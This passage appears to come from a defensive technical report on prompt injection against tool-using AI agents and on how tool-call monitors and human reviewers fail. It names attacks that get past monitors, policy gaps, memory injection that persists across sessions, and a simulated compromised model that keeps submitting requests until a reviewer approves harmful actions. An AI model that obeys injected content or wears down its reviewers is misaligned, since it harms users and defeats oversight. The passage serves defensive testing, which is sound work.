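The first three groups account for the attacks that still succeeded against AGENTCAP with GPT-4o. A monitor for tool calls can't stop an attack that only tries to make the agent say something. For example, four of the five attacks that AgentDojo scored as successful against NOMOS on the travel tasks only required the agent to recommend a hotel.

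Unbound arguments and missing labels are easier to fix because they are gaps in the policy. A tester can find unbound arguments by changing every argument of every tool, one at a time, in an otherwise legitimate call and investigating any change that the monitor allows. To find missing labels, the tester can plant a marked value in each field that the agent reads and check whether it can reach a sensitive argument.

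Catching bad content in a permitted action usually requires human judgement. In a simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, a reviewer examined actions that untrusted data might have influenced. This reduced the average harm from a fully compromised model by 62% and required 0.57 reviews per ordinary task. Without a monitor, the model could keep submitting requests until the reviewer approved something severe, which happened in every run. Limiting the model to one approval request per task reduced this to 17% of runs. The simulation assumes a reviewer error rate, so these figures only illustrate why the monitor and a limit on requests should come before the reviewer.

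Tests that reset the system after each task can't detect harm that carries over between sessions. ToolFence, by Li and colleagues, describes memory injection, in which untrusted content returns from shared storage in a later session. The firm can test for this by planting an instruction on Monday, letting the assistant save its notes, and starting a new session on Tuesday. AGENTCAP, by Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, leaves tracking across sessions to future work, so its scores don't cover this case.

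Faults in the trusted base can undo all the other protections. On AgentDojo's travel tasks, the policy for NOMOS allowed a calendar event only if the user had requested its title and participants. The compiled rule checked only that the user had requested some change, so an injected hotel booking got onto the calendar. The monitor applied the rule correctly, and its log would have shown a valid decision. The firm can test its safeguard against such faults by putting a wrong account number in a copy of the supplier list and checking that the payment service refuses it.
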